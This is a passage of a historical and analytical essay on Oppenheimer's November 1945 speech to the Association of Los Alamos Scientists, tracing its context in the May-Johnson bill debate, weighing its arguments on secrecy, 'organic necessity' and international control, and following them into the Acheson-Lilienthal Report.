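# Oppenheimer's speech to the Los Alamos scientists, 2 November 1945

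## Who was Oppenheimer speaking to, and what was in dispute?

On the evening of 2 November 1945, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer gave a speech in the cinema at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico where he had directed the design of the first atomic bombs. He had resigned as director seventeen days earlier. His audience was the Association of Los Alamos Scientists (ALAS), which people at the laboratory had founded that August to speak publicly about atomic energy. He argued that science cannot live with secrecy, that the bomb had changed the relations between nations, and that no country could handle it alone. In the speech he also justified the work and described what he hoped would come of it. More recently, people have quoted it in arguments about artificial intelligence.

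Los Alamos was one site of the Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran from 1942, with British and Canadian help, to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Oak Ridge in Tennessee produced enriched uranium and Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium. Physicists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had built the first reactor. Oppenheimer's staff at Los Alamos turned the two metals into weapons and tested one in the desert on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. The bombs killed well over 100,000 people, most of them civilians, and Japan surrendered within days.

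### What scientists had already asked for

Project scientists were worried about what would follow the war before the bomb existed. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how the fear of a German weapon faded once the war turned against Germany, and many of the scientists began to fear a nuclear arms race instead.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and become a consultant to the project, raised that fear with Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone had used it, and to propose international control (regulation of the technology and its materials by agreement between states) while no country yet had an arsenal to give up. He met Churchill in May 1944 but failed to persuade him. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic when they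 met in August. In September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, rejected the idea in writing and ordered inquiries into Bohr.

Bohr had more success at Los Alamos, at least with Oppenheimer. The electronics specialist William Higinbotham heard a few of Bohr's talks in Oppenheimer's living room. In memoirs his daughter later compiled, *Who was Willy Higinbotham?* (Higinbotham and Schletter, 2015), he recalled that Bohr was almost inaudible and that the whole subject then seemed "confusing and not very important to me." Oppenheimer did take it in, and in his speech, which the laboratory has published in full as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (Oppenheimer, 2023), he credited Bohr with helping the group conclude that there was only one solution.

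Scientists in Chicago argued more openly. In June 1945 seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, signed the Franck Report. They warned that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret indefinitely and that an arms race would follow. They advised against using the bomb on Japan, and proposed either demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, or keeping it secret for as long as possible. The Interim Committee, which advised President Harry Truman on the bomb, reconsidered the question on 21 June and did not change its position.

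Oppenheimer was on the other side of that decision. He sat on the committee's scientific panel, which advised in June that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (Teaching American History, *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*). The panel added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political problems that atomic power would raise.

In July the physicist Leo Szilard tried again, with a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the full surrender terms and refused them. Seventy scientists at the Chicago laboratory signed it, but Truman never saw it. Szilard also asked the physicist Edward Teller to collect signatures at Los Alamos. Teller first went to Oppenheimer, who told him that people in Washington were already weighing the matter and that the laboratory's scientists should stay out of it. Nobody at Los Alamos signed.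 The people who filled the cinema in November therefore came from the project's politically quiet laboratory, which had stayed quiet partly because of Oppenheimer.

### The association

That changed in about two weeks. According to Higinbotham's memoirs, some sixty people met on 20 August and agreed to form an organisation, though they were unsure whether it should also deal with scientists' own welfare. Before the next meeting, he wrote, it had become clear to everyone that international control was the vital issue and should be the only one. About five hundred people came on 30 August and voted overwhelmingly to found ALAS. They elected an executive committee that included the physicists Victor Weisskopf and Robert Wilson, with Higinbotham, to his surprise, as chairman.

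The founding motion said that the group would promote the use of scientific advances "in the best interests of humanity," and that scientists' special knowledge gave them responsibilities beyond those of other citizens. Higinbotham's memoirs call these "special social responsibilities," while the University of Chicago's guide to the group's papers, which the archive directory SNAC reproduces in *Association of Los Alamos Scientists*, has "special political and social responsibilities." The word "political" matters because the members disagreed about whether their responsibilities were political. They settled on three points for the public: there is no secret, there is no defence, and there must be world control. According to Higinbotham and Schletter, Teller accepted the first two but refused the third because he considered it a political conclusion, not a technical one. Szilard's answer,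 which reached Los Alamos later, was that you don't shout "fire" in a crowded theatre without telling people where the exits are.

The slogans rested on technical judgements. The founders expected future bombs to be many times more effective and available in large numbers. They thought it impossible to intercept every attacker, and they expected other countries to need only "a few years" to build their own bomb. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, was estimating that the Soviet Union would need fifteen. The founders also asserted that international control was technically feasible and need not hinder peaceful research.

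For the first two months they could say little of this in public. In *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, a history of the scientists' movement (the campaign by project scientists for civilian and international control), Drueding (2004) traces the silence to a request from the War Department. She thinks Groves's order probably came through laboratory leaders such as Oppenheimer.

### Truman's message and the May-Johnson bill

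Truman ended the silence on 3 October 1945 with a message to Congress on atomic energy. The text (Truman Library, 1945) has two halves that do not fit together well.

Truman began with the domestic half, which he called the more urgent. He asked for an Atomic Energy Commission that would own the government's plants and materials, license their use, and write security rules enforced by penalties. He wanted it to interfere "as little as possible" with private research. In the international half he called atomic energy "too revolutionary to consider in the framework of old ideas" and warned of a "desperate armament race." He proposed talks, first with Britain and Canada and then with other nations, about exchanging scientific information and possibly renouncing the bomb. The talks would not cover the manufacturing processes.

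The bill that accompanied the message, named after Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, put the message's domestic proposals into legislative form. Lawyers working with the War Department and the Interim Committee had drafted it. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the bill would have given the commission sole custody of raw materials, plants, technical information and patents, and would have allowed military officers to hold its two top posts in some circumstances. The penalties for breaking security frightened scientists most. The history *The May-Johnson Bill* gives them as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine; the museum gives the same fine but five years in prison.

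May's committee held one day of hearings, on 9 October, at which Groves and the wartime science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant spoke in favour of the bill. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge protested at the haste as much as at the bill's contents, and got a second day of hearings on 18 October. They complained that the commission would answer to nobody, not even the President, and that its security rules could hide the policies critics might want to attack. They also said that physicists could not work under a law that made it a crime to discuss results with colleagues, and that military involvement in research would tell other countries that the United States regarded atomic energy as a weapon to guard.

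Oppenheimer accepted the bill, with misgivings. *Oppenheimer*, a biography by the sociologist Charles Thorpe, follows his week (Thorpe, 2006). On 16 October he resigned and accepted an Army-Navy award on the laboratory's behalf, giving a short address about "a world united, before this common peril." One resident remembered that "he spoke to us, and for us." The next day he told a Senate subcommittee, "The Johnson bill, I don't know much about." The day after that he told May's committee that the bill deserved support because Bush, Conant and the former Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, supported it. He conceded that a commission acting unwisely "could stop science in its tracks," but said that one had to find wise commissioners.

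Despite the deference, Oppenheimer and Howard Curtis, who spoke for the Oak Ridge scientists, disagreed about whether a bad domestic law would make international control, which both men wanted, harder to get. Curtis told the senators that nobody could separate free research from secret bomb work, so keeping the "secret" would end American science, and international control was the only way out. Oppenheimer replied that people had kept military secrets before and could do it again without much harm to research. He saw the bill as a stopgap that would let the work go on until an international body existed.

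ALAS took this badly. Its members had believed that Oppenheimer was closely involved in preparing the bill and had relied on him to improve it, and now he had told the Senate that he hardly knew it. One scientist described their next meeting with him as "the coolest reception" he had ever seen Oppenheimer get from colleagues. On 25 October Weisskopf advised the executive committee to stop assuming that the administration was on its side, and to study "Oppie's suggestions" more critically. By the end of the month delegates from every major project laboratory were in Washington founding a national body, the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Oppenheimer was not part of it. (The bill later stalled, and Congress passed a different law in 1946.)

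### Navy Day

Truman spoke again on 27 October, in Central Park, with much of the fleet at anchor in the Hudson. Time's report, *The Presidency*, put the crowd at perhaps a million and described it as unmoved by a speech that said little new. But Truman's tone on the bomb had shifted. He called American possession of it "a sacred trust" and said the thoughtful people of the world knew the country would not violate it. He still hoped that nations would one day outlaw atomic weapons. According to the full text, reprinted by the blog Lex Anteinternet in *Saturday, October 27, 1945. Navy Day* (2025), he also said that the bomb "does not alter the basic foreign policy of the United States," and that talk of it making navies and armies obsolete was "100 percent wrong."

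This nearly contradicts the message of 3 October, which had held that old ideas could not contain the bomb. Twenty-four days later, the bomb was said to make existing policy more urgent. A trust of this kind also has only one trustee, which alarmed scientists who wanted the bomb under an international body. Six days later, Oppenheimer singled this out as unilateral action, meaning that one country, or one country and its closest ally, would decide alone.

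### What he could and could not say

Oppenheimer opened by saying that he would have liked to speak sooner, "but I couldn't talk to you as a director." He did not explain why. The obvious reading is that a director answered to the Army, and that anything he said about policy would have sounded like the laboratory's position.

Resigning removed only one of the two constraints on him. He was still a technical adviser to the Secretary of War, and through him to the President. People had told him things in confidence in that work, so he would not report what "Mr. A thinks and Mr. B doesn't think." He also said he knew little about practical politics, which is hard to take at face value because he had testified to both houses of Congress two weeks earlier.

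In the speech, Oppenheimer did not name or discuss the pending May-Johnson bill, although it angered his listeners more than anything else. He discussed secrecy as a matter of principle and as a problem between nations.

Thorpe describes ALAS members packing the cinema and interprets the evening as an effort to repair the damage. On this reading, Oppenheimer offered the scientists a high purpose, asked them to trust the administration, and cast himself as the link between them. The timing fits, and Oppenheimer did praise both Stimson and Truman's message to Congress. But Thorpe's account of the evening quotes the praise and omits the complaint that followed, about the "insistent note of unilateral responsibility" in the President's statements. Oppenheimer could have left that complaint out if he had only wanted to smooth things over.

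### How the speech survives

The American Institute of Physics holds a sound recording on phonograph records, catalogued as Oppenheimer's *Speech given at Association of Los Alamos Scientists meeting* (1945). A written text was circulating within weeks. On 25 November Edith Warner, a friend and neighbour of Oppenheimer's near Los Alamos, wrote to him that reading the speech had been very satisfying and that she hoped he did not mind her having it; the Los Alamos Daily Post prints her letter in *A Letter From Edith Warner To Robert Oppenheimer*. The historian Alice Kimball Smith took the title of *A Peril and a Hope*, her book on the scientists' movement, from the speech. In an interview at the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, she dated the speech to mid-October, when the award ceremony took place. The two are easy to confuse because people call both his farewell.

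Smith and Weiner first published the text in *Robert Oppenheimer* (1980), their edition of his letters. In a review, Holton (1981) describes the speech as previously unpublished.

Many readers encounter the speech in a shortened form that changes it. The version on the Carleton College site, Oppenheimer's *The fix we are in* (1945), takes its text from Smith and Weiner but skips several pages. It omits the passage on secrecy, the four proposals for an agreement between nations, the tribute to Bohr and everything about Truman, all without an ellipsis. Another cut is marked with an ellipsis but is worse in one respect, because it changes what a remark appears to mean. In the full text, Oppenheimer says that he cannot repeat what officials told him in confidence, and adds "I don't think that's important." In the shortened text, those words directly follow his remark about practical political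 problems, so he seems to be dismissing politics.

The Carleton version also has a different word in the best-known sentence. In the full text and in Thorpe, Oppenheimer says that a scientist believes it is good to give mankind the greatest possible power over the world, "to deal with it according to its lights and its values." "Lights" here means understanding, so people will use the power as well as they know how. Carleton has "rights," which turns a remark about human judgement into one about entitlement. This is probably a scanning error, since the same page also misspells Oppenheimer's and Weiner's names in its source note. The recording could confirm which word he used.

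A second abridgement, *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech* (1945) on the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's site, has the word "lights," keeps the secrecy passage and marks its cuts. It too leaves out the four proposals and the remarks on Truman. Someone who reads only these two versions will find a reflection on science and conscience, but will not learn that Oppenheimer criticised the President in the speech or proposed that nobody make any more bombs.

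## What does the speech argue, step by step?

Oppenheimer began with physics. He said that physicists had reluctantly learned from relativity and atomic theory that a familiar word or concept need not match anything in the real world, and that this experience might help them accept more radical views about the bomb than other people would find natural. He also mentioned complementarity, Bohr's principle that atomic physics needs mutually exclusive descriptions, such as an electron as a wave and as a particle, which no single picture can replace.

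Day (2001), in *Oppenheimer on the Nature of Science*, considers Bohr the most formative influence on Oppenheimer's thought and says that Oppenheimer's twenty-one-year effort to explain science and its relation to society began with this speech. The letters and later lectures that Day quotes support this. In the speech itself, though, Oppenheimer uses complementarity for little more than asking his listeners to keep an open mind. Bohr's influence is easier to see in the speech's political argument.

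Oppenheimer then compared the bomb with two earlier upheavals. In the Renaissance many Christians had felt threatened by science, and in the nineteenth century the theory of evolution had seemed to endanger the values people lived by. He warned that the comparison was imperfect, because the bomb contained no revolutionary idea. Nuclear fission had not been hard for anyone to understand, and he did not feel that anyone at Los Alamos had learned very much, in a deep sense, from following it up. But he argued that the bomb, like those earlier upheavals, put the existence and the value of science in danger. Day thinks he may have meant an internal danger as well as the obvious external one of secrecy: scientists might be unable to take responsibility for what they had done without undermining themselves as a community.

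Oppenheimer gave three reasons why the shock of the bomb was so great. First, work at the frontier of science had turned with extraordinary speed into something that affected many living people, and potentially all of them. Second, scientists had made the weapons as well as supplying the theory, a fact he called "quite accidental in many ways." Third, the bomb had arrived so suddenly that people had no time to get used to it.

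### Organic necessity

Oppenheimer went through the reasons people had given for joining the work on the bomb. They feared that Germany would get it first, and in the early days they thought the war might be very long, or impossible to win, without it. These reasons "wore off a little" once victory was certain. Some people came out of curiosity or a sense of adventure, and he approved of both. Others argued that since atomic weapons were possible in principle, the world ought to know what they could do and deal with it, and would be most ready to do so after a terrible war. People also thought the work had a better chance of ending well in the United States than anywhere else. Oppenheimer said he believed all of this and thought he had said all of it himself at one time or another.

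Oppenheimer had given the first reason during the war, when he told the physicist Isidor Rabi that the Nazis did not allow them the option of leaving the weapon alone. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), a collection of quotations about the project, includes the remark. In November 1945 he listed that reason with the others, then gave a more basic one. He said they had done the job because it was an "organic necessity." He argued that a scientist "cannot stop such a thing" because a scientist believes it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power over it.

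Oppenheimer's "cannot" rests on what scientists believe to be good, so it is a claim about a vocation. According to Day's later book *The Hope and Vision of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Thorpe also reads Oppenheimer's thought this way, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber's ideas about vocation. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History introduces its excerpts by saying that Oppenheimer justified the bomb as inevitable instead of apologising for it. He did not apologise, but "inevitable" is not quite right, because he would have had to argue that somebody else would have built the bomb, and he didn't.

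Believing that knowledge is good gives someone a reason to find out whether a chain reaction can explode, but not to manufacture weapons for use on cities, and the desert test in July had already answered that question. Oppenheimer's other remarks weaken the argument further. He had just told the same audience that scientists had become weapon-makers more or less by accident and had learned little from it. *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948) described the war's effect on pure science as at least temporarily disastrous. Day reports that he also later held that the scientists of the Manhattan Project had acted largely as engineers, whose proper aim is power and control rather than the understanding a scientist seeks. If building the bomb was engineering, a scientist's love of knowledge does not explain why he had to build it.

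The older reason, the race with Germany, may be the better one. The historian Richard Rhodes quoted this passage with admiration in a 2018 lecture in Santa Fe, but he himself defended the project as a race against Germany, which he called "an act of desperation." That defence justifies starting the project but does less to justify continuing it after Germany had dropped out.

### The physicist who left

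Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who reached Los Alamos with the British team in January 1944, faced that question. In *Rotblat Account*, he describes a dinner that March at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Bohr also talked to him about an arms race between East and West. When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In the obituary *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

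Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* (1989), that he had himself proposed bomb research at Liverpool after the war began, and that he felt a special responsibility because of it. Before deciding, he had asked his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice. Wertenstein would not advise him but said that he himself would not do such work. Rotblat later stopped working on the bomb, and nobody would say that either man had ceased to be a scientist.

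Oppenheimer's phrase does describe the people who stayed quite well. Rotblat asked himself why colleagues who had joined out of fear of Germany did not also quit, and the reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to see whether the calculations would come true, and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He didn't claim to be better than them, and wrote forty years later that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

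The best reply on Oppenheimer's behalf is that "stop" has two meanings. When he says that a scientist cannot stop such a thing, he may mean that a scientist cannot give up the work, or that a scientist cannot bring it to a halt. Rotblat's departure refutes the first claim but not the second, because the laboratory still tested a bomb within seven months of his leaving.

But this reply gives a different explanation for the necessity. A project survives the loss of one physicist because a government is paying for it and can find another. The same would be true of a shell factory, and it has nothing to do with believing that it is good to learn. The loss of one physicist also doesn't show what would have happened if fifty people had gone. The security staff at Los Alamos made sure that Rotblat's departure would not lead others to ask that question. They had a thick file accusing him of planning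 to take the secrets to the Soviets. Their chief conceded that the file was worthless, but he forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Oppenheimer thought scientists were responsible mostly for what came after the bomb was made. He said in the speech that being a scientist includes being "willing to take the consequences." At the 1954 hearing over his security clearance, in a passage Day quotes, he explained that he had helped to bring about a revolution in warfare and so needed to be as responsible as he could about what came of it. This is a serious kind of responsibility, and he acted on it. But it excuses making the bomb only if nobody had a choice about making it, and each person at Los Alamos did have a choice.

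Oppenheimer does not seem to have been comfortable with the excuse. In the 1948 article he wrote that physicists "have known sin," an odd word for something they could not help. Time's *Science Expiation* reported the article as a frank admission of guilt. In October 1949 a government advisory committee he chaired opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds. Truman overruled the committee, but its advice would have been pointless if such things could never be stopped.

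### Secrecy

Oppenheimer based his case against secrecy on the same account of what a scientist is. He said that secrecy strikes at the root of science, because nobody can be a scientist without believing that it is good to learn and that it is of the highest value to share knowledge with anyone who is interested. In his view, rules that treat future science as a danger to be watched and managed express a philosophy incompatible with that belief. He thought some of the scientists' complaints about controls were "on a rather low plane" because they amounted to saying that secrecy was a nuisance, which he was willing to put up with.

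Los Alamos is an awkward case for Oppenheimer's argument against secrecy. Hundreds of scientists had worked there in secrecy for more than two years with great success, and only two weeks before the speech he had told senators that people could keep military secrets without much harm to research. He could answer that the laboratory had not been doing science, which fits what he later said about the war, but he would then have to give up his argument from organic necessity, which assumes that building the bomb was a scientist's work. A better answer is that science can draw on earlier open research for a while. The physics behind the bomb came from open journals before the war, and in the speech he was defending "science of the future." Secrecy at Los Alamos was also partial. Rotblat remembered a council that met every other week, where section heads presented their problems and Oppenheimer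 summed up. In this milder version of the argument, secrecy harms science over time, so a few successful years of secret work do not count against it.

Oppenheimer did not ask for the design of the bomb to be published, though the duty to share with anyone who is interested would, taken alone, require it. Later in the speech he returned to secrecy and treated it as a political question, and as another matter unfit for "unilateral action." Since he wanted nations to handle atomic energy jointly, he thought they should also decide jointly who may know what about it. He added that he was not defending the existing classification rules, many of which he found ridiculous.

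Oppenheimer held that openness (the free exchange of knowledge and of scientists between countries) is a value that belongs to science and that no scientist can give up, but that openness about atomic secrets is a policy for nations to agree on. These views are compatible because a commitment to openness is a reason for an agreement to lean that way, while the parties still decide its terms and timing. The second view also implies, although Oppenheimer did not spell this out, that a government that gave the secret away on its own authority would be acting as unilaterally as one that kept it. He did not say how a scientist who knows a secret should behave while no agreement exists.

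### From a new weapon to a pilot plant

Before making the case for cooperation, Oppenheimer addressed two arguments people used to avoid it. Some said the real importance of atomic energy was its peaceful benefits. He expected those benefits to be large but thought talk of them was a way to "wiggle out." Others said weapons had always grown more destructive, the atomic bomb was just one more, and some protection would turn up.

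He answered them on technical grounds. The first bombs could already destroy ten square miles, and later ones would be more powerful, not too hard to make, and cheap for any strong nation. Atomic bombs also shifted the advantage from defence to attack. He thought these changes of quantity together had "all the character of a change in quality." An air defence that shoots down nine bombers in ten might save a city from ordinary raids, but the tenth could still destroy the city if it carried an atomic bomb. He was right that other strong nations could build the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

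A danger that everyone shares makes cooperation desirable, because everyone would gain from removing it. It doesn't show that cooperation was necessary, since something else might prevent disaster, or that governments will cooperate. Oppenheimer called the bomb as common a problem as defeating the Nazis had been for the Allies, but this comparison makes the task look easier than it was. The Allies had an enemy outside the alliance, whereas the nations that had to cooperate over the bomb threatened each other.

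Oppenheimer argued against one alternative, in which a country says it knows what is right and uses the bomb to persuade others to agree. He said such a country would end up trying to prevent a disaster by force of arms. He did not discuss the arrangement that followed, in which two hostile powers each kept enough bombs to deter the other. He took the stronger claim, that international control was the only solution, from the discussions with Bohr and reported it without proving it. A defender of the claim could say that deterrence only postpones the problem. In 1952 a panel he chaired concluded, in a passage Rhodes quotes, that knowledge of the bomb would outlast any system of control and that one side or the other would probably make it again in a major war. If so, ending war is necessary in the long run, but the panel's conclusion gives no reason to think it is possible.

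Oppenheimer's most original argument was that atomic weapons gave nations a new field in which to begin working toward a world without war. Advocates of world government had welcomed the bomb as a new argument for their cause, but he said they were partly missing the point, because there had always been good arguments. In this field, vested interests were weaker than elsewhere (though serious in the United States, he admitted), scientists already had international traditions, and the technical work was so unfamiliar that nations might form a community of interest around it. He called the control of atomic weapons a "pilot plant" for a world without war, after the small installations in which engineers test a process before building at full scale. For the same reason, he disliked proposals that aimed only at outlawing atomic weapons, after which everyone could go back to "a good, clean war."

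This part of the speech clearly draws on Bohr. In a 1964 talk at Los Alamos, printed in Meade's *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023), Oppenheimer read out a memorandum that Bohr had written in March 1945. Bohr argued that "the very novelty of the situation should offer a unique opportunity," that an understanding on the bomb could help settle older disputes, and that the ties between scientists of different nations would be useful. He also warned that an approach made after rivals had begun to prepare would look like coercion.

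That warning exposes a weakness in the pilot plant argument. Laboratories, factories and military plans create the vested interests whose absence made the new field promising, so the case for starting there gets weaker every year. Oppenheimer partly saw this. He said that something may have been lost when no clear policy followed the first use of the bomb, and that "there may be tragedy in that loss." Yet he also suspected that people in other countries would be slow to understand the bomb, and that the best opportunities might therefore be further off than he had long thought. These two views partly conflict. The pilot plant comparison is also weak because engineers run a pilot plant when little depends on it, whereas this trial involved the most powerful weapon in existence, which governments had strong reasons to guard. In 1964 he conceded that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave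 "any shred of hope" that an early approach would have worked.

### The common bond and Lincoln

Oppenheimer most wanted to "hammer home" how large a change of spirit all this required. He said that Americans rightly cherished democracy, and that many parts of the world had none. But he thought the bond with other people everywhere was more profound than the things Americans were willing to die for. He returned to this when he criticised Truman's unilateral tone, pointing out that there were 140 million Americans and two billion people on earth. He argued that an absolute commitment to American values, in denial of everyone else's views, could not be the basis of an agreement, though he was not saying that the values themselves were mistaken.

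Oppenheimer then said that as a young man he had wondered why Lincoln did not declare from the start that the Civil War was a war to abolish slavery. In recent months he had come to see the wisdom of Lincoln's choice. Lincoln saw that the war would also decide whether there would be one community at all, so he put the Union first and trusted that a united people would go on to end slavery. Coming straight after the remarks on democracy, the comparison seems to ask Americans to put a world community ahead of spreading their own deepest convictions, and to trust that those convictions would prevail within it. Oppenheimer never mentioned the Soviet Union, but he very probably had it in mind.

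Oppenheimer said he hoped his analogy with Lincoln was not completely good, since Lincoln's case had meant war. The analogy is also weak because Lincoln was preserving a union that already had a constitution, a government and an army, while Oppenheimer was asking for a community that did not exist. Lincoln also issued the Emancipation Proclamation in the middle of the war rather than leaving slavery to the conflict of ideas. Any delay in ending slavery harmed the enslaved. The corresponding harm in 1945 would have fallen on people living under dictatorships, and Oppenheimer did not weigh it.

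### Four proposals

To make his proposal more concrete, Oppenheimer sketched an interim agreement that he thought might work, which the parties would reconsider and rewrite after a year or two. The participating nations would set up a joint atomic energy commission to develop power and research tools. It would work under only the broadest directives, and heads of state would have no power to review its work. The nations would also create a system for "more or less forcing" the exchange of scientists and students, because he thought merely permitting it would not be enough. The agreement would also require that nobody make bombs.

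He called these "very simple things," but a commission that no head of state can overrule would require countries to give up a great deal of sovereignty. He also said nothing about inspection, penalties for cheating, or what should happen to existing bombs. Perhaps he meant the exchange of scientists to partly replace inspection, since a country would find it hard to hide a weapons programme while foreign physicists were visiting its laboratories. Bohr had made a similar connection in his memorandum, where he described free access to information as necessary for common security. Oppenheimer did not make this connection himself, and he said he did not know whether the proposals were good ones.

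### What scientists should do

Not all scientists shared these views, and he picked out three mistakes that he thought rare but a little dangerous. Some of his colleagues wanted convenient arrangements for carrying on research and paid little attention to the conditions that give research its meaning. Members of ALAS who were fighting the May-Johnson bill mainly to protect their laboratories may have felt criticized by this. Others said that the country needed free and strong science in order to fight better wars, which he called "a profound mistake." Still others wanted to hand the bombs to the United Nations for police purposes and get back to physics. He objected to all three ideas because he thought the people who held them were trying to avoid the hardest problem, which was how nations could live together without war.

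Oppenheimer ended by describing scientists' duties, beginning with scrupulous honesty when they gave technical advice. He thought this was harder than it sounds, because officials often asked questions in a form that made any answer misleading. Scientists also had to distinguish what they knew from what they hoped. He expected them to go on disagreeing and thought this healthy, but said they should not lose confidence in one another, because so much depended on fraternity with scientists abroad. He also said they must not give up their belief that knowledge is good for the world.

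Then he qualified that belief. "We are not only scientists; we are men, too," he said, and scientists depend on other people morally as well as materially, because the value of science has to lie in the world of men. He ranked scientists' bonds with other people above their bonds with each other. This is hard to reconcile with his appeal to organic necessity. If science gets its value from what it does for people, then concern for people can be a reason to stop a piece of work, and "if you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing" is not a complete answer. Oppenheimer did not draw this conclusion or mention Rotblat, who had acted on a reason of that kind eleven months earlier.

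## What became of his proposals?

On 16 November 1945, two weeks after the speech, Oppenheimer gave a public version of it to the American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia. The society printed it as *Atomic Weapons* (Oppenheimer, 1946). He began by saying that his audience had good reason to want to hear how to make a bomb, and that it would not be a dull story, but that the President had said it was too dangerous to tell. He talked instead about how physicists had come to know things they could not discuss in such a hall.

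In public, Oppenheimer repeated much of the Los Alamos argument, including the pilot plant and the claim that knowledge is good in itself, but he was harsher about the weapon and vaguer about the remedy. He called the bomb "an evil thing" by the standards of the world he and his audience had grown up in. He also warned that it was cheap. The project had cost two billion dollars and produced two bombs for use on Japan, or a billion dollars each, but a country repeating known steps could make them for about a thousandth of that. A colleague had advised him not to dwell on such terrors in case people turned against science. Oppenheimer thought that what anyone said now would matter little if people lived to see a war with these weapons.

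He left out the joint commission, the ban on making bombs and the criticism of Truman, and said it was not for him to specify the first steps. He kept the idea that any arrangement should be provisional, and he kept the exchange of scientists, although "more or less forcing" it had become "encouragement and cultivation." He also said the exchange would help nations trust one another about what they were doing in atomic energy, a reason he had not given at Los Alamos. He denied that he was proposing a kind of intelligence service, although visiting physicists would have served some of the same purposes.

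On 15 November 1945, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada committed themselves to seeking international control of atomic energy. Their Agreed Declaration gave three reasons: the bomb was destructive on a new scale, there was no adequate defence against it, and no nation could keep a monopoly. Two of these are close to what the Association of Los Alamos Scientists (ALAS) had been saying since August. Teller had refused to endorse world control, which the three leaders were now seeking, because he considered it too political.

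### The scientists win at home

Higinbotham became the first chairman of the new Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. According to the historian Jessica Wang, some thirty scientists went to the capital between October and December and gained influence "in excess of their numbers" (quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). They gave interviews and radio talks and lobbied against the May-Johnson bill. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's plants and laboratories at the start of 1947.

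The scientists did much worse on secrecy. The McMahon Act created a category called "restricted data," which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power, until the commission chose to release it. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty, whereas the penalty in the May-Johnson bill had been years in prison. The act also barred sharing information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This cut off even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Oppenheimer had hoped that exchanging information would help bring about an international agreement, but Congress postponed much of that exchange until after an agreement was in place.

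News of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, while Congress was still debating, and support for both civilian and international control fell. Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have leaked the story, though they allow that it could have come from the FBI.

The fight over the domestic law seems to have harmed the prospects for international control, whichever side won. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that it led Republicans and conservatives, who sided with the military on domestic control, to side with it on international control too. It also took up the scientists' time. Barton Bernstein, a historian they quote, found that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy into winning civilian control than into analysing the plans for international control.

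### An authority that owned the dangerous work

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to the creation of a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Secretary of State James Byrnes needed an American position for it, and appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee handed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group, which also included Oppenheimer and three company executives. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the others knew very little about atomic energy and that Oppenheimer taught them and then drafted most of the plan. (This is unfair to at least one of them, Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto, who had contributed to a wartime study of atomic power.)

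After seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, now called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They had started by trying to make inspection work, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone would never work.

Power stations and bombs use the same ore, and a reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium, so much of a peaceful programme is nearly identical to a military one. If a treaty permitted the first and banned the second, inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. They would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon and understand the work as well as the people doing it, because they could not search effectively for a factory that used a principle unknown to them. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant of the kind that separated uranium at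 Oak Ridge. Inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Able people would not want such a dreary job, and the people being inspected would resent them, Americans as much as anyone. Every government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. No nation could legally do any of this. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, the mine itself would be the violation, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. The Authority would still need inspectors, but mostly to look for secret mining.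 Its staff would be hard to fool, and their jobs would be worth having, because they would be doing the most advanced work.

Nations and companies would keep the activities that the consultants considered safe, under licence and light supervision. These included using radioactive tracers and running small research reactors and power reactors that burned "denatured" fuel, which was mixed with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process, but thought it would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one such reactor into a few weapons.

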